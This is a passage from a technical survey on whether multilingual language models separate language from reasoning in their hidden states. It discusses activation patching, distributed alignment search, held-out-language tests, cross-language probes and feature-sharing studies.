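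Selection is a serious alternative explanation for the gains that came without a loss of fidelity. Searching separately for each language could produce most of the MGSM improvements by chance, in English as well as Swahili. It could not explain the trend with dose, and it could not easily explain the rank-one gain that survived correction for 37 comparisons.

Any moderate disturbance of the middle layers might also sometimes help, for instance by stopping a model from repeating itself or by shortening its responses. Removing and amplifying the language component have opposite effects, which is evidence against this explanation, but only a comparison with other directions can rule it out. One could repeat the whole procedure, including the search over strengths for each language, with a null subspace that changes the states by the same amount. Choosing the strengths on half of the problems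 and measuring joint accuracy on the other half would prevent the search from inflating the results for either subspace. If the language subspace still did better without a change in the output language, interference would become the most likely explanation.

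## Swapping parts of the state between languages

Ablation tests whether a model needs the language component, but it may leave a state unlike any the model normally computes. If performance drops, it is hard to tell whether the missing component or the unusual state is responsible. Replacing the component with the same component from another run disturbs the state less. Suppose we give a model working on a French problem the language component from an English problem. If the model then answers the French problem correctly, but in English, the component probably controls the language and not the solution.

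### Activation patching

This test uses activation patching, which means copying all or part of a hidden state from one run into another and observing the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the model on the first prompt, saves a hidden state, and writes it over the corresponding state while the model processes the second. If the model then continues with "Paris" instead of "Rome", the saved state carried information about the location, and later layers used it.

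Patching changes the output only if some later computation uses what the researcher copied, so a changed output shows that the model uses it. A probe can't show this, because a model can hold information that it doesn't use, as Elazar and colleagues found with BERT.

To copy only the part inside a subspace with basis U, from run B into run A, one sets

h′ = h(A) + UUᵀ(h(B) − h(A))

Replacing UUᵀ with I − UUᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, copies everything else instead. In both cases, each part of the new state comes from a real run, though the combination may be new.

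### A swap in two directions

Let run A process problem A in French and run B process problem B in English. If U separates language from reasoning, the model in run A should answer as follows:

| Copied from run B into run A | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A's answer in French |
| The language part | A's answer in English |
| The rest | B's answer in French |
| The whole state | B's answer in English |

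Of the two middle rows, the third is the harder test of the reasoning part. In both, the researcher changes the state at one token position, and all the earlier tokens still come from problem A in French. Later layers can read those tokens again. After a swap of the language part, the earlier tokens help the model recover A's answer even if the swap damaged the reasoning at the patched position. After a swap of the rest, they make B's answer less likely, so the model can give B's answer only if the copied part carried it.

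The additive model explains when a swap gives a state that the language model would produce in a normal run. In the earlier invented example without interaction, "ninety-two minus seven" has the state (0, 3, 2) in French, "twelve minus seven" has the state (2, 1, 2) in English, and the language lies along the first axis. Copying the first coordinate from the English run into the French one gives (2, 3, 2), which is the state of "ninety-two minus seven" in English. With the interaction, the French state of "ninety-two minus seven" is (0, 3, 4), and the swap gives (2, 3, 4). The English state is still (2, 3, 2), so no run on either question produces the swapped state. The language model might ignore the difference or get the calculation wrong, and we can only find out by checking its output.

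Two control swaps would make the predictions more specific. Copying the language part from another French problem should change nothing. Copying the rest of the state from the English version of problem A should also change nothing. If the model switches to English, the rest of the state contains language information that the model uses. This control would test whether the language information Punglia and colleagues found outside their subspaces has any effect.

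Grade-school mathematics problems are poorly suited to this design. Their answers are numbers, and "85" looks the same in French and English. The model would have to write its answer in words, and even then "six" is spelled the same in both languages. A more serious difficulty is that the last token's state holds only what the model has computed by that point. If the model needs to write out several steps, it will retrieve the problem's quantities from the earlier tokens, which still belong to problem A. Copying the rest at the last token would then be unlikely to produce B's answer, even if the state separates cleanly. Copying the states at all tokens is possible, but a French problem and an English one rarely have the same number of tokens, and their quantities appear in different places. The design works best when the model computes the answer before it writes the first word.

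### Concepts and output languages in word translation

Translating single words meets that condition, and the most thorough patching experiments across languages use it. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, gave the smallest Llama-2 prompts with five worked translations and a sixth word to translate. In one run, the model had to translate the German word for "book" into Italian. In the other, it had to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the whole state of the last token from the first run into the second, one layer at a time, and repeated this for 200 pairs of prompts. The most probable answer depended on the layer:

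| Layer of the copied state | Most probable answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

The middle row is the second row of the two-way design, the original problem answered in the other run's language. Dumas and colleagues conclude that the model determines the output language first and the concept a few layers later. *Language Defaults Before Content* found the same order, but the order may depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work by Fierro and colleagues on recalling facts, in which the concept arrives at an earlier layer than the language.

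The state specifies the language at an earlier layer than the concept, which doesn't require the two to be separate within a state. At layer 14, the last token's state already specifies Italian but not yet the concept "book", so copying it changes only the language. From layer 17 on, the state contains both, so copying it transfers both.

To get "book" in Chinese, they instead patched the last token of the word to be translated, copying its state at a chosen layer and all later ones. The model then translated "book" into Chinese with high probability when the copying began at any layer from 0 to 15. So the model can take a concept from a German-to-Italian prompt and express it in the language that another prompt asks for. The copied state might hold either the concept in a form common to all languages or the German word, which the model then translates into Chinese.

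Dumas and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by averaging. They took states for "book" from five prompts with different pairs of languages and patched in the mean. If each state were a common concept vector plus a language vector, the mean would keep the concept vector intact. If the concept existed only in language-specific versions, the mean would mix five incompatible versions, and the translation should get worse. The translation improved instead, in Llama-2 and several other models. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages didn't produce this improvement, so ordinary noise reduction doesn't explain it.

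This is good evidence for a large shared component, but weaker evidence against an interaction, meaning a part specific to each combination of concept and language. If that part is unrelated across languages, averaging over five languages reduces its squared length to a fifth. A mean can therefore work well even when the interaction in each single state is considerable. The improvement from averaging might also be a sign of an interaction, since averaging helps only if it removes something harmful.

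The choice of languages is also a problem, because the target language, Chinese, was one of the five input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian). One of the five averaged states therefore came from the Chinese word for "book", which was the correct answer. Leaving Chinese out of the average would show how much this contributed.

A further experiment partly avoids this difficulty. Dumas and colleagues had the model write a definition of a word, and replaced the word's states with means over prompts in other languages. When the target language was English or French, it was not among the source languages. They scored the definitions by their similarity to those in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. The definitions were about as good as those the model wrote when given the word itself, or slightly better. The output is a whole sentence, but the concept is still single and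 simple, since the words came from a list of 200 things that can be drawn. Dumas and colleagues point out that more complex concepts might behave differently, as might words with no ready equivalent in other languages, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods.

### Directions that carry over between languages

If languages share a representation, a direction found in one language should have the same effect in another. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* by adding directions to the state instead of swapping parts of it. They hypothesize that a model maps different kinds of input, including languages, arithmetic and code, into a common space in its middle layers, and that this space is closest to the language that dominated training.

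Their first tests observe the states without changing them. In four models, the states of 5,260 English sentences were more similar to those of their Chinese translations than to those of unrelated Chinese sentences, mostly in the middle layers. When Llama-3 read Chinese text, the logit lens favored the English version of the next word from layer 17 until shortly before the output. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, English text instead passed through a stage closer to Chinese. This suggests that English has a special role only because of its share of the training data. BLOOM, whose training data were more balanced, showed no clear intermediate language, although its states for translations were also similar.

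To test whether the models use this common space, Wu and colleagues took the difference between the hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" and added a scaled version of it to Llama-3's hidden states as the model continued Spanish and Chinese texts. The English difference changed the sentiment of the continuations about as effectively as one computed from Spanish or Chinese words, and the continuations were about as relevant to the text as those produced without the intervention. So a sentiment direction affects later layers in much the same way in all three languages.

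Their arithmetic experiment comes closer to reasoning. The model had to continue an equation such as "4=1+", where the natural next token is "3". At the plus sign, they added the difference between the states for the English words "two" and "three". They counted a trial as a success if the model wrote "2" and then added 1 to correct the sum, giving "4=1+2+1". At the best strengths, this happened in more than 90% of 846 equations. They interpret the correction as a change in the model's reasoning, but an unedited model could also supply the missing 1 from the text "4=1+2". Giving the unedited model that text and counting how often it continues with "+1" would show whether the edit contributed to the correction.

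Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) changed parts of the computation separately while Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers described the model's activity using features, which are learned components that each respond to a recognizable concept. They found separate groups of features for the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applies to, and the output language, and replaced one group at a time. Replacing "small" with "hot" made the model answer "cold" in all three languages. Replacing the operation made it give a synonym, and replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. This is closer to the two-way design than the other experiments are, and it includes an operation as well as a concept. However, the groups are a few selected features, not two complementary parts of the state,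 so the results don't show that everything outside the language features contains no information about language.

Together these experiments are fairly strong evidence that models can combine a concept with an output language that came from elsewhere. But most of them concern single words. The antonym task applies one operation to one word, and the arithmetic task requires one subtraction. The J-space swaps went a little further by using questions with an unspoken intermediate step, but they replaced concepts rather than a language subspace. None of these experiments swapped the language part of a state while a model solved a multi-step problem, where Zhao and colleagues claim language interferes.

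### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Researchers can choose which part of a state to swap by searching for directions that make the swap succeed, instead of estimating the part from averages. The best-known method is distributed alignment search (DAS). *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes how DAS uses gradient descent to learn a rotation of the state space, so that copying a few of the rotated coordinates produces the intended output as often as possible. However, a direction can make the swap succeed even if the model itself doesn't use it.

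Makelov and colleagues show this with a network of three neurons that copies its input. For an input x, the neurons take the values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so it equals x and comes entirely from the third neuron. The first neuron varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so they call it disconnected. They call the second dormant because it is always zero, though it would change the output if it weren't.

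Suppose the network runs on x = 1, which gives the state (1, 0, 1), and a researcher patches in values from a run on x = 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). Copying the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output of 5. Copying only the first or only the second neuron leaves the output at 1. The researcher could also patch along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The difference between the two states is (4, 0, 4), and its projection onto v is (2, 2, 0). Adding this to the original state gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the run on x = 5, even though the patch doesn't change the third neuron, which carries the signal. The projection transfers half of the difference in the disconnected first neuron to the dormant second neuron, which changes the output.

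The same thing could happen with language. The value along one direction might differ between French and English without affecting the output, while another direction could change the output language but normally has the same value in both. Copying the value along a direction between these two would switch the output language, so that direction would look like the place where the model stores language.

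Makelov and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Each test sentence named two people, such as Mary and John, then repeated one name, as in "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word was the name that had appeared only once, here "Mary". The model relies partly on which of the two names came first, so the researchers patched between sentences that differed only in that order. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100%, the preference is gone, and above that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

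| What they copied | Hidden neurons of the feed-forward block in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the feed-forward block, copying only the learned direction had a substantial effect, while copying all the neurons slightly strengthened the original answer. Most of the effect vanished without the part of the direction that the block's output matrix maps to zero. This is what the three-neuron example predicts. Overfitting to particular sentences doesn't explain the effect, because the test sentences used new names, objects and templates. Makelov and colleagues even found effective directions after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

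The result was much better in the residual stream, where the direction kept nearly all of its effect without the part that three attention heads important for this task don't read. (They used these heads because no direction in the residual stream is disconnected from every later block.) They argue that the residual stream is safer in general because everything the model adds at a token position has to pass through it. This is reassuring for language subspaces, which researchers estimate in the residual stream.

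Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute whether such directions should be called illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the technical definition of an illusion, so the test could reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

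The three-neuron network lends some support to the first objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that one can rotate its coordinates, without changing the function it computes, so that v becomes the axis that carries the signal and the other two axes become a disconnected and a dormant one. They answer that in a real model such a rotation would mix the neurons of a feed-forward block with the residual stream, which have different roles. This is a reasonable defense of their GPT-2 example, but it helps less within the residual stream, which has no such boundary between components. For a language swap, it may be more useful to ask how much of the effect the model itself produces than to debate whether the effect is an "illusion".

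### When a part does more than the whole

In both columns of the GPT-2 results, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole state that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this is possible. Let Δ be the difference between the states of the two runs, and let z be the score of the new answer minus the score of the old one. If w is the gradient of z, the vector that gives the change in z for a small change in each coordinate, copying the whole state changes z by approximately w·Δ. Copying the part inside U changes it by approximately w·(UUᵀΔ). The two parts of Δ add up to Δ, so

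w·Δ = w·(UUᵀΔ) + w·(Δ − UUᵀΔ)

To first order, the effects of copying the two parts therefore add up to the effect of copying the whole state. One part can have a larger effect than the whole state only if the other part has a negative effect, meaning that copying that other part alone would move the output toward the old answer.

For instance, let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Copying the whole state changes z by 1. Copying only the component along the direction halfway between Δ and w, 22.5 degrees from each, changes z by 1.21. The component at right angles to that direction contributes −0.21. The larger effect doesn't mean that the halfway direction isolates the difference between the runs better. The runs differ only in the first coordinate, but copying along the halfway direction also changes the second.

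How much a single direction can gain in this way depends on the angle θ between w and Δ. The largest possible effect, relative to that of the whole state, is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

This is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 1.5 at 60 degrees, and 3.3 at 79.7 degrees. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees just before the output, on tasks with two possible answers. At that angle, most of the difference between two runs is at right angles to what the output depends on, so effects can be greatly inflated.

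How far a learned swap exceeds the effect of copying the whole state depends on its training objective. DAS usually minimizes cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a larger effect until the model gives the new answer a probability close to 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS directions in fourteen models at the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has the same effect as replacing the entire input. The median effect of DAS was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, to a squared error that targets the effect of replacing the entire input, the same starting directions led to a median effect within 3% of the target. In six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and position in the sentence. Much of the excess disappeared when they held the model's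 attention weights fixed, so learned directions often work by drawing attention to a position that the model would otherwise have largely ignored.

Tanyel and Ayvaz did not test swaps between languages, but their result implies that a language subspace learned by DAS would need more scrutiny than one estimated from averages. MEAN-SVD and DIFFPCA use only the hidden states, not the output, so nothing in them favors an inflated effect. The most similar method that Tanyel and Ayvaz tested is the difference between two class means, and its total effect across the locations inside the network was 0.88 times that of whole-state patching. A direction halfway between that difference and the mean gradient reached 2.11 times, without any training. A MEAN-SVD subspace would also need more scrutiny if a researcher had chosen its layer and rank because they gave the largest change in the output.

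### Checking a swap against the whole state

As a remedy, Tanyel and Ayvaz propose reporting every partial effect next to the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. Copying the whole state doesn't require choosing directions, so it measures what the model itself transmits there.

The two-way design needs this comparison twice, once for the language and once for the problem. There are four candidate answers, A's and B's in each language. To measure the language effect, one can average the scores of the two English answers and subtract the average of the two French ones. To measure the problem effect, one subtracts the average for A's answers from the average for B's. Suppose that copying the whole state from the English run raises the language measure by 6.0 units, which multiplies the odds of English over French by about 400. The two parts might then give any of these invented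 results:

| Copied part | Separated | Shared | Suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language part | 5.6 | 3.1 | 9.0 |
| The rest | 0.4 | 2.9 | −3.0 |
| Sum | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The first pattern fits a separation, because swapping the language part changes the output language nearly as much as swapping the whole state does, and swapping the rest hardly changes it. For the problem measure, almost all of the effect should come from swapping the rest. In the second pattern, the subspace contains only about half of the language information that the model uses, so the claim of containment fails in a way that matters for the output.

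The language part has its largest effect in the third pattern, 9.0 units, but this is not evidence of a cleaner separation. The real English state produces a change of only 6.0 units, so the rest of that state would have to cancel a third of the language part's effect. Such cancellation can be real. Makelov and colleagues cite attention heads that work against the answer other heads support, and their own residual-stream direction had a larger effect than the whole state, even though they consider it faithful. Repeating the swap would help test whether the excess is real, using either a subspace estimated without reference to the output or an objective that targets 6.0 units instead of rewarding the largest change. If the effects become 5.6 for the language part and 0.4 for the rest, the excess came from the search for the subspace.

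The sums are exact only to first order. If copying each part alone gave 5.5, the sum would be 11.0, far above 6.0. That could happen if the state held two copies of the language signal and either was enough to switch the output. If neither part had much effect alone, the model might need both together. In either case, the additive comparison no longer applies, and one has to look at the two swaps separately.

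The check also requires a layer and token where copying the whole state changes the output. In the translation experiment by Dumas and colleagues, copying the last token's state before layer 12 changed nothing, so swapping either part there could not have had a visible effect. Between layers 12 and 16, copying the whole state changed the language but not the concept. It changed both only from about layer 17 onward, so a swap at that token can compare the two rows of the design only in those later layers.

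A result that passes can still be wrong. In the three-neuron network, v combines a neuron that nothing reads with one that is always inactive. Yet copying the component along v changes the output by 4, as much as copying the whole state, and copying the rest changes it by 0, which looks like a perfect separation. Makelov and colleagues could identify such a direction in GPT-2 because they knew which matrix, or which attention heads, read the state next. The equivalent check for a language subspace would be to find the blocks that turn the language signal into words of that language, and test whether the swap still works when it copies only what those blocks read.

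## Testing on new languages, new tasks and separately trained models

Researchers estimate a language subspace from particular problems, languages and models, so it may apply only to those, even if it passes a swap test. To find out how well it generalizes, they have to test it on ones they didn't use in the estimate.

### What each held-out test rules out

| Kept out of the fit | Explanation that a success rules out |
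|---|---|
| Problems | The subspace reflects the content of the fitted problems |
| A corpus | It reflects the format, style or translator of one collection |
| A language | It is only a list of labels for the fitted languages |
| A language family or script | It relies on words, endings or letters that related languages share |
| A task | It exists only for arithmetic |

Punglia and colleagues ran the first two tests, on held-out MATH problems and on MGSM, where their subspaces captured less.

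Because MGSM is public, a model may have seen its problems in training even if they weren't used to estimate the subspace. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested three R1-Distill-Qwen models for memorized answers. They took MGSM problems that a model could solve without writing out any reasoning and changed one number in each to change the correct answer. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, still gave the old answer for 31% of the English problems and 52% of the Swahili problems. These figures are upper limits on memorization, since about 10% of the edits mistakenly left the correct answer unchanged. But they suggest that editing the hidden states could raise MGSM accuracy partly by improving recall. Changing the numbers in the test problems would help rule this out.

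Tests on new languages guard against another kind of memorization. *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* (2021) points out that when a probe for a grammatical property also works in a language it wasn't trained on, memorization can't explain its success, except where the languages share morphemes, such as a common word ending. Related languages can share morphemes, so a separate test needs to leave out a whole language family. Six of the eleven MGSM languages are Indo-European (Bengali, English, French, German, Russian and Spanish), so a fit that leaves out only French still includes Spanish.

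We can partly separate the effects of script and language family. Suppose we fit a subspace on English, French, German and Spanish, then test it on Russian, which is related to them but uses a different alphabet, and on Swahili, which is unrelated but uses the same alphabet. If the subspace works better for Russian, family probably matters more than script. But the model is also much better at Russian than Swahili, which could also explain the result.

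### Leaving one language out

With eleven languages, the test for a new language goes as follows:

1. Leave out one language, such as Telugu, and fit the subspace on the other ten. MEAN-SVD can then return at most nine meaningful directions.
2. Measure how much of the difference between Telugu and the other languages the subspace captures, using problems that were not in the fit.
3. Do the same with null subspaces of equal rank, also built without Telugu.
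4. Remove the subspace while the model solves Telugu problems, and score accuracy, language fidelity and joint accuracy. Choose the layers and the strength on the other ten languages only.
5. Repeat the procedure for each of the other languages.

Step 4 also prevents a search over strengths from inflating the result, because the Telugu scores can't influence the choice.

In step 2, comparing Telugu with only one other language can make the subspace appear to capture the Telugu effect when it doesn't. Suppose the eleven language effects are equally long and at right angles to one another, and there is no interaction. The nine-dimensional subspace then captures none of the Telugu effect, but it captures 45% of the difference between Telugu and French, because that difference includes the French effect, and 90% of the French effect's squared length lies in the subspace. To avoid this, we can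 subtract the average of the other ten versions of a problem from the Telugu version. The subspace captures 0% of that difference, the correct result for Telugu.

Low capture shows that ten languages are not enough to find a general language subspace, but even a capture of 0% would not refute separation. The additive model holds perfectly in this example, and the problem effects could be at right angles to all eleven language effects. Telugu's offset is in a direction that the other ten languages don't reveal.

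To check whether capture is low on Telugu because the language adds a new direction, we can add Telugu to the fit and measure capture again on Telugu problems not used in the fit. If capture rises to the level of the other languages, Telugu had a stable offset of its own. If it stays low, the difference between Telugu and the other languages varies from problem to problem, which is evidence against the additive model unless the variation is noise.

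Some evidence suggests that languages differ mainly in their offsets, meaning that their states have different means but vary along similar directions. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022) estimated a subspace for each language's states, passing through that language's mean. Projecting one language's states onto another language's subspace made the model much worse at predicting text. But when that subspace was first shifted to the first language's mean, projecting onto it had nearly the same effect as projecting onto the first language's own subspace, at least in the middle layers.

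High capture of a new language would be more informative than low capture, provided the null subspaces captured much less. The shared directions might still not represent language itself. The model fails on many problems in both Swahili and Telugu, so a direction that represents failure, estimated partly from Swahili, could also capture part of the Telugu difference.

Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Punglia and colleagues left out a language. Both fitted and tested their subspaces on the same eleven. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) used a similar design for response formats instead of languages. A model can express the same judgment as "True", "A" or "1", depending on the instructions. The method estimates an "expression subspace" from the differences between seven such formats, and uses it to isolate the judgment from the way the model expresses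 it. The test was on formats left out of the fit:

| Answer that meant "correct" | Ordinary classifier, AUROC | Isolated judgment, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No | 64.0% | 78.1% |
| False | 66.5% | 78.7% |
| 0 | 78.7% | 80.9% |

A subspace estimated from some surface forms can therefore help with others. For languages, one could train a classifier on English states to predict whether the model will solve a problem, remove a subspace fitted on ten languages, and test the classifier on an eleventh. It is hard to predict whether this would work, because languages differ in many more ways than response formats do.

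### Probes that cross languages

One can also transfer a probe for something related to reasoning, instead of the language subspace. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) did this for problem difficulty in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*. They had GPT-5.1 translate about 4,000 American competition problems into 20 languages, and recorded the state at the last prompt token in four models. They then trained a linear probe on about 3,000 of the problems in a single language to predict how hard each problem is for people, and tested it on the remaining 1,000 in all 21 languages.

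The score was the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty, which is 1 if the probe puts the problems in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes averaged 0.822 in the language they were trained on and 0.783 in others, using the best layer for each. The best layer was around layer 30 of 32 for the training language and around layer 16 for other languages. Using the later layer for other languages lowered the correlation by 0.177, while using the earlier layer for the training language lowered it by only 0.014. The other three models showed the same pattern at different depths.

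The drop in rank correlation in the late layers must come from an interaction or from noise that differs between languages, because a constant offset between languages can't cause it. A linear probe computes w·h plus a constant. Under the additive model, translating every problem from language s into language t adds the same number, w·(g(t) − g(s)), to every prediction, which can't change their order. There is much less sign of an interaction or such noise in the middle layers, where Zhao and colleagues remove the language component.

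It is less certain that the probes detect anything about reasoning. Digits and equations stay the same in translation, so a probe could predict difficulty partly from the notation or the length of the problem. Civelli and colleagues also chose the layer and the probe's regularization by performance on the test problems, which makes the correlations slightly too high. They point out that a probe can't show whether the model uses the information. Steering a model with a difficulty direction from another language would test whether it does.

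Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, studied whether models recognize unsolvable problems. They translated 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants into French and Greek. The variants lack necessary information or contain a contradiction. The researchers then trained probes to classify problems as solvable or unsolvable from the hidden states of six models as they wrote their solutions. A probe trained on all available languages was never significantly worse than a probe for one language, and in several cases was significantly better. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues conclude that the models encode solvability in a largely universal way.

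But this doesn't test transfer to a new language, because the universal probe was trained on every language in the test. It also had up to three times as many training examples. And it could succeed without a common direction. Suppose English, French and Greek states each encode solvability along a different direction, with the three at right angles. A probe whose weights are the sum of the three directions would work in every language, even though the languages share no direction. Training on English and French and testing on Greek would distinguish this case from one where the languages share a direction.

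The probes may also have relied on an answer already stated in the text. One of the two prompts allowed the model to declare a problem unsolvable, and the states came from tokens throughout its response. Some of those tokens may therefore have come after the model wrote that the problem had no solution.

### Sharing depends on the model and the layer

Even if a result holds for new languages, it may not hold for other models. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, compared five models on MGSM problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. A sparse autoencoder is a network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, called features. Theirs used 128 features for each state. They counted how many of the 128 were active in two languages for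 the same problem:

| Model | Layers examined | Shared features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15–30 | 87–96% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16–26 | 11–62% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21–34 | 13–51% |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–20 | 1–17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11–27 | 4–6% |

In the two Qwen models, sharing rose with depth. All five models are of similar size, so size doesn't explain the differences.

Most of the sharing in Gemma has little to do with the problem, so its figure is weaker evidence of a common representation than it looks. Bogdanov and Huang copied the values of the shared features from one language's run into another's and measured the change in the next-token probabilities. In the layer of Gemma that they used for control tests, features from a different problem disturbed the output about as much as features from the same problem. They attribute this to the fact that about 90% of Gemma's features are shared regardless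 of the problem. Across all five models, though, features from the same problem were less disruptive in 12 of the 14 comparisons.

They then trained a second autoencoder that was rewarded for giving similar features to the same problem in any language. This made the features geometrically more similar at nearly every layer. The disruption per swapped feature fell at all 25 Qwen layers, but at only 14 of the 37 Llama and Phi layers and none of the 16 Gemma layers. Geometric similarity therefore does not reliably predict whether parts of two states are interchangeable.

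The study probably overstates how much the languages share. Bogdanov and Huang kept only the problems that a model solved in all six languages. For Llama, this left 60 problems, about nine of them for testing. All six languages are common in training data, and the autoencoders were trained on all of them. The most consistently shared features respond more to things like the end of a sentence or the phrase that introduces the answer than to the calculation in the middle.

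In *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026) compared weights instead of features. They scored each weight by its absolute value times the size of its input, and selected those with high scores on GSM8K but not on general reading or exam questions. They did this separately for English, German, French and Hindi. In all three models, the selected weights overlapped most between languages in the intermediate layers. The overlap was well above chance except in the first and last few layers.

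English and Hindi overlapped least, but part of this comes from the measure, which divides the number of weights the two sets share by the number in at least one of them. Suppose the English set has 200 weights and the Hindi set has 100, all of which are also in the English set. The overlap is 100/200, or 0.50. Two sets of 100 with only 70 weights in common score higher, at 70/130, or 0.54. English had the largest set in these models, and Shomali and colleagues give this as one possible explanation for the low overlap. The share of the smaller set that lies in the larger one would be a better measure here.

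Overlap between weights is weak evidence about subspaces, because the same weight can process both content and language. Deleting a tiny fraction of the selected weights in Qwen3-4B considerably raised accuracy on the English problems, but this gain was misleading. When Shomali and colleagues read the responses, they found that the model had improved mainly in its output format and its use of the worked examples.

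### Latent reasoning in strong and weak languages

Separation in the hidden states also presupposes that the model does some of its reasoning there, and Liu and colleagues found that this varies widely between languages. They let a model write out its reasoning, cut the text off at different points, and asked for the answer immediately. If a(r) is the accuracy when the model sees a fraction r of its reasoning, and g(r) is the share of those correct cases in which the answer already appears in the visible text, their latent reasoning score is

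LRS = ∫₀¹ a(r) (1 − g(r)) dr

A high score means that the model often knows the answer before it has written it down. Besides MGSM, they used translated problems from AIME, a much harder competition:

| Model and benchmark | English | Thai | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, MGSM | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 32 billion parameters, MGSM | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 32 billion parameters, AIME | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

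Despite these differences, Liu and colleagues found with the logit lens that the correct answer rose through the layers in a similar way in every language. They suggest that the languages share a latent reasoning pathway centered on English. But the answers are numbers written with the same digits in all eleven languages, so we should expect some of this similarity near the output.

Similarity to English also varies by language. German states were almost as similar to their English counterparts when the model answered incorrectly as when it answered correctly. Thai states were more similar when the answer was correct, and Swahili states were less similar in both cases. Moving states toward English, as Zhao and colleagues' edit does, might therefore have different effects in German, Thai and Swahili.

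On AIME problems, the states contain little of the answer in any language until the model has written much of its solution. A separation found in the prompts of grade-school problems may not hold for AIME problems, where much of the reasoning depends on text the model has not yet written.

### Tasks other than arithmetic

Mathematics is an unusual test of separation because much of it looks the same in every language. It may also draw on a narrow ability. When Shomali and colleagues slightly increased their selected weights, the change mostly corrected calculation errors and hardly altered the logic of the model's solutions.

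A stricter test would be to fit the language subspace on MATH, fix its rank, layers and strength, and then apply it to deduction problems without numbers. Zhao and colleagues reported gains on common-sense and exam questions, but searching over strengths on tests of that size could produce such gains by chance.

*Steering beyond Language* (2026) reports a benefit on a different kind of task, comparing text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts in uses such as search. The method builds a subspace from differences between languages and removes it from the embeddings, which improved results with LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. On an English benchmark, removing too few directions was less effective, and removing many made the embeddings worse, perhaps because the subspace then included some of the meaning. English texts don't differ in language, so the removed directions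 must also contain other variation that interferes with comparing them. This may be related to the gains that Zhao and colleagues saw on English questions. However, comparing texts requires much less than solving a problem, and a model that only produces embeddings can't answer in the wrong language.

Other tasks can also show whether the part that languages share is reasoning. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied how models make a verb agree with its subject, across 29 languages and five model families. They copied the output of one attention head at a time between prompts that differed in the subject, and recorded which heads helped restore the correct verb form. These heads were similar across languages that mark agreement. The heads for languages that don't mark it, such as Chinese, were less similar to those of the first group. English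 was in between, and was closer to the first group in the third person singular, where it adds an -s to the verb.

Verb endings are ordinarily considered surface language, but a language model uses shared mechanisms to produce them in many languages. A method that defines the language part as whatever differs between languages would leave much of these mechanisms in the remainder. This is another reason the remainder does not measure reasoning.

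### Two languages in a model trained from scratch

In models trained on web text, it is hard to know whether languages share a representation because of common words, translated pages or something else. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* avoids this difficulty by using small transformers trained on two artificial languages with no tokens in common. Each model has one layer and a residual stream of 128 dimensions, and learns addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around as on a clock with 113 hours. Twenty models learn only addition, and another 20 also learn to name the larger of two numbers.

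The researchers estimated an answer subspace for each language. They averaged the states at the equals sign over all problems with the same answer, subtracted the overall mean, and kept the eight directions along which the 113 averages differ most. This is close to a direct estimate of the reasoning part, since it comes from differences between answers within one language. They then removed various subspaces of rank eight from the states while preserving the mean. At the end of the network, accuracy on addition fell by:

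| Subspace removed | Addition only | Addition and larger number |
|---|---|---|
| Own language | 99.2 points | 98.4 points |
| Other language, same model | 98.9 points | 97.9 points |
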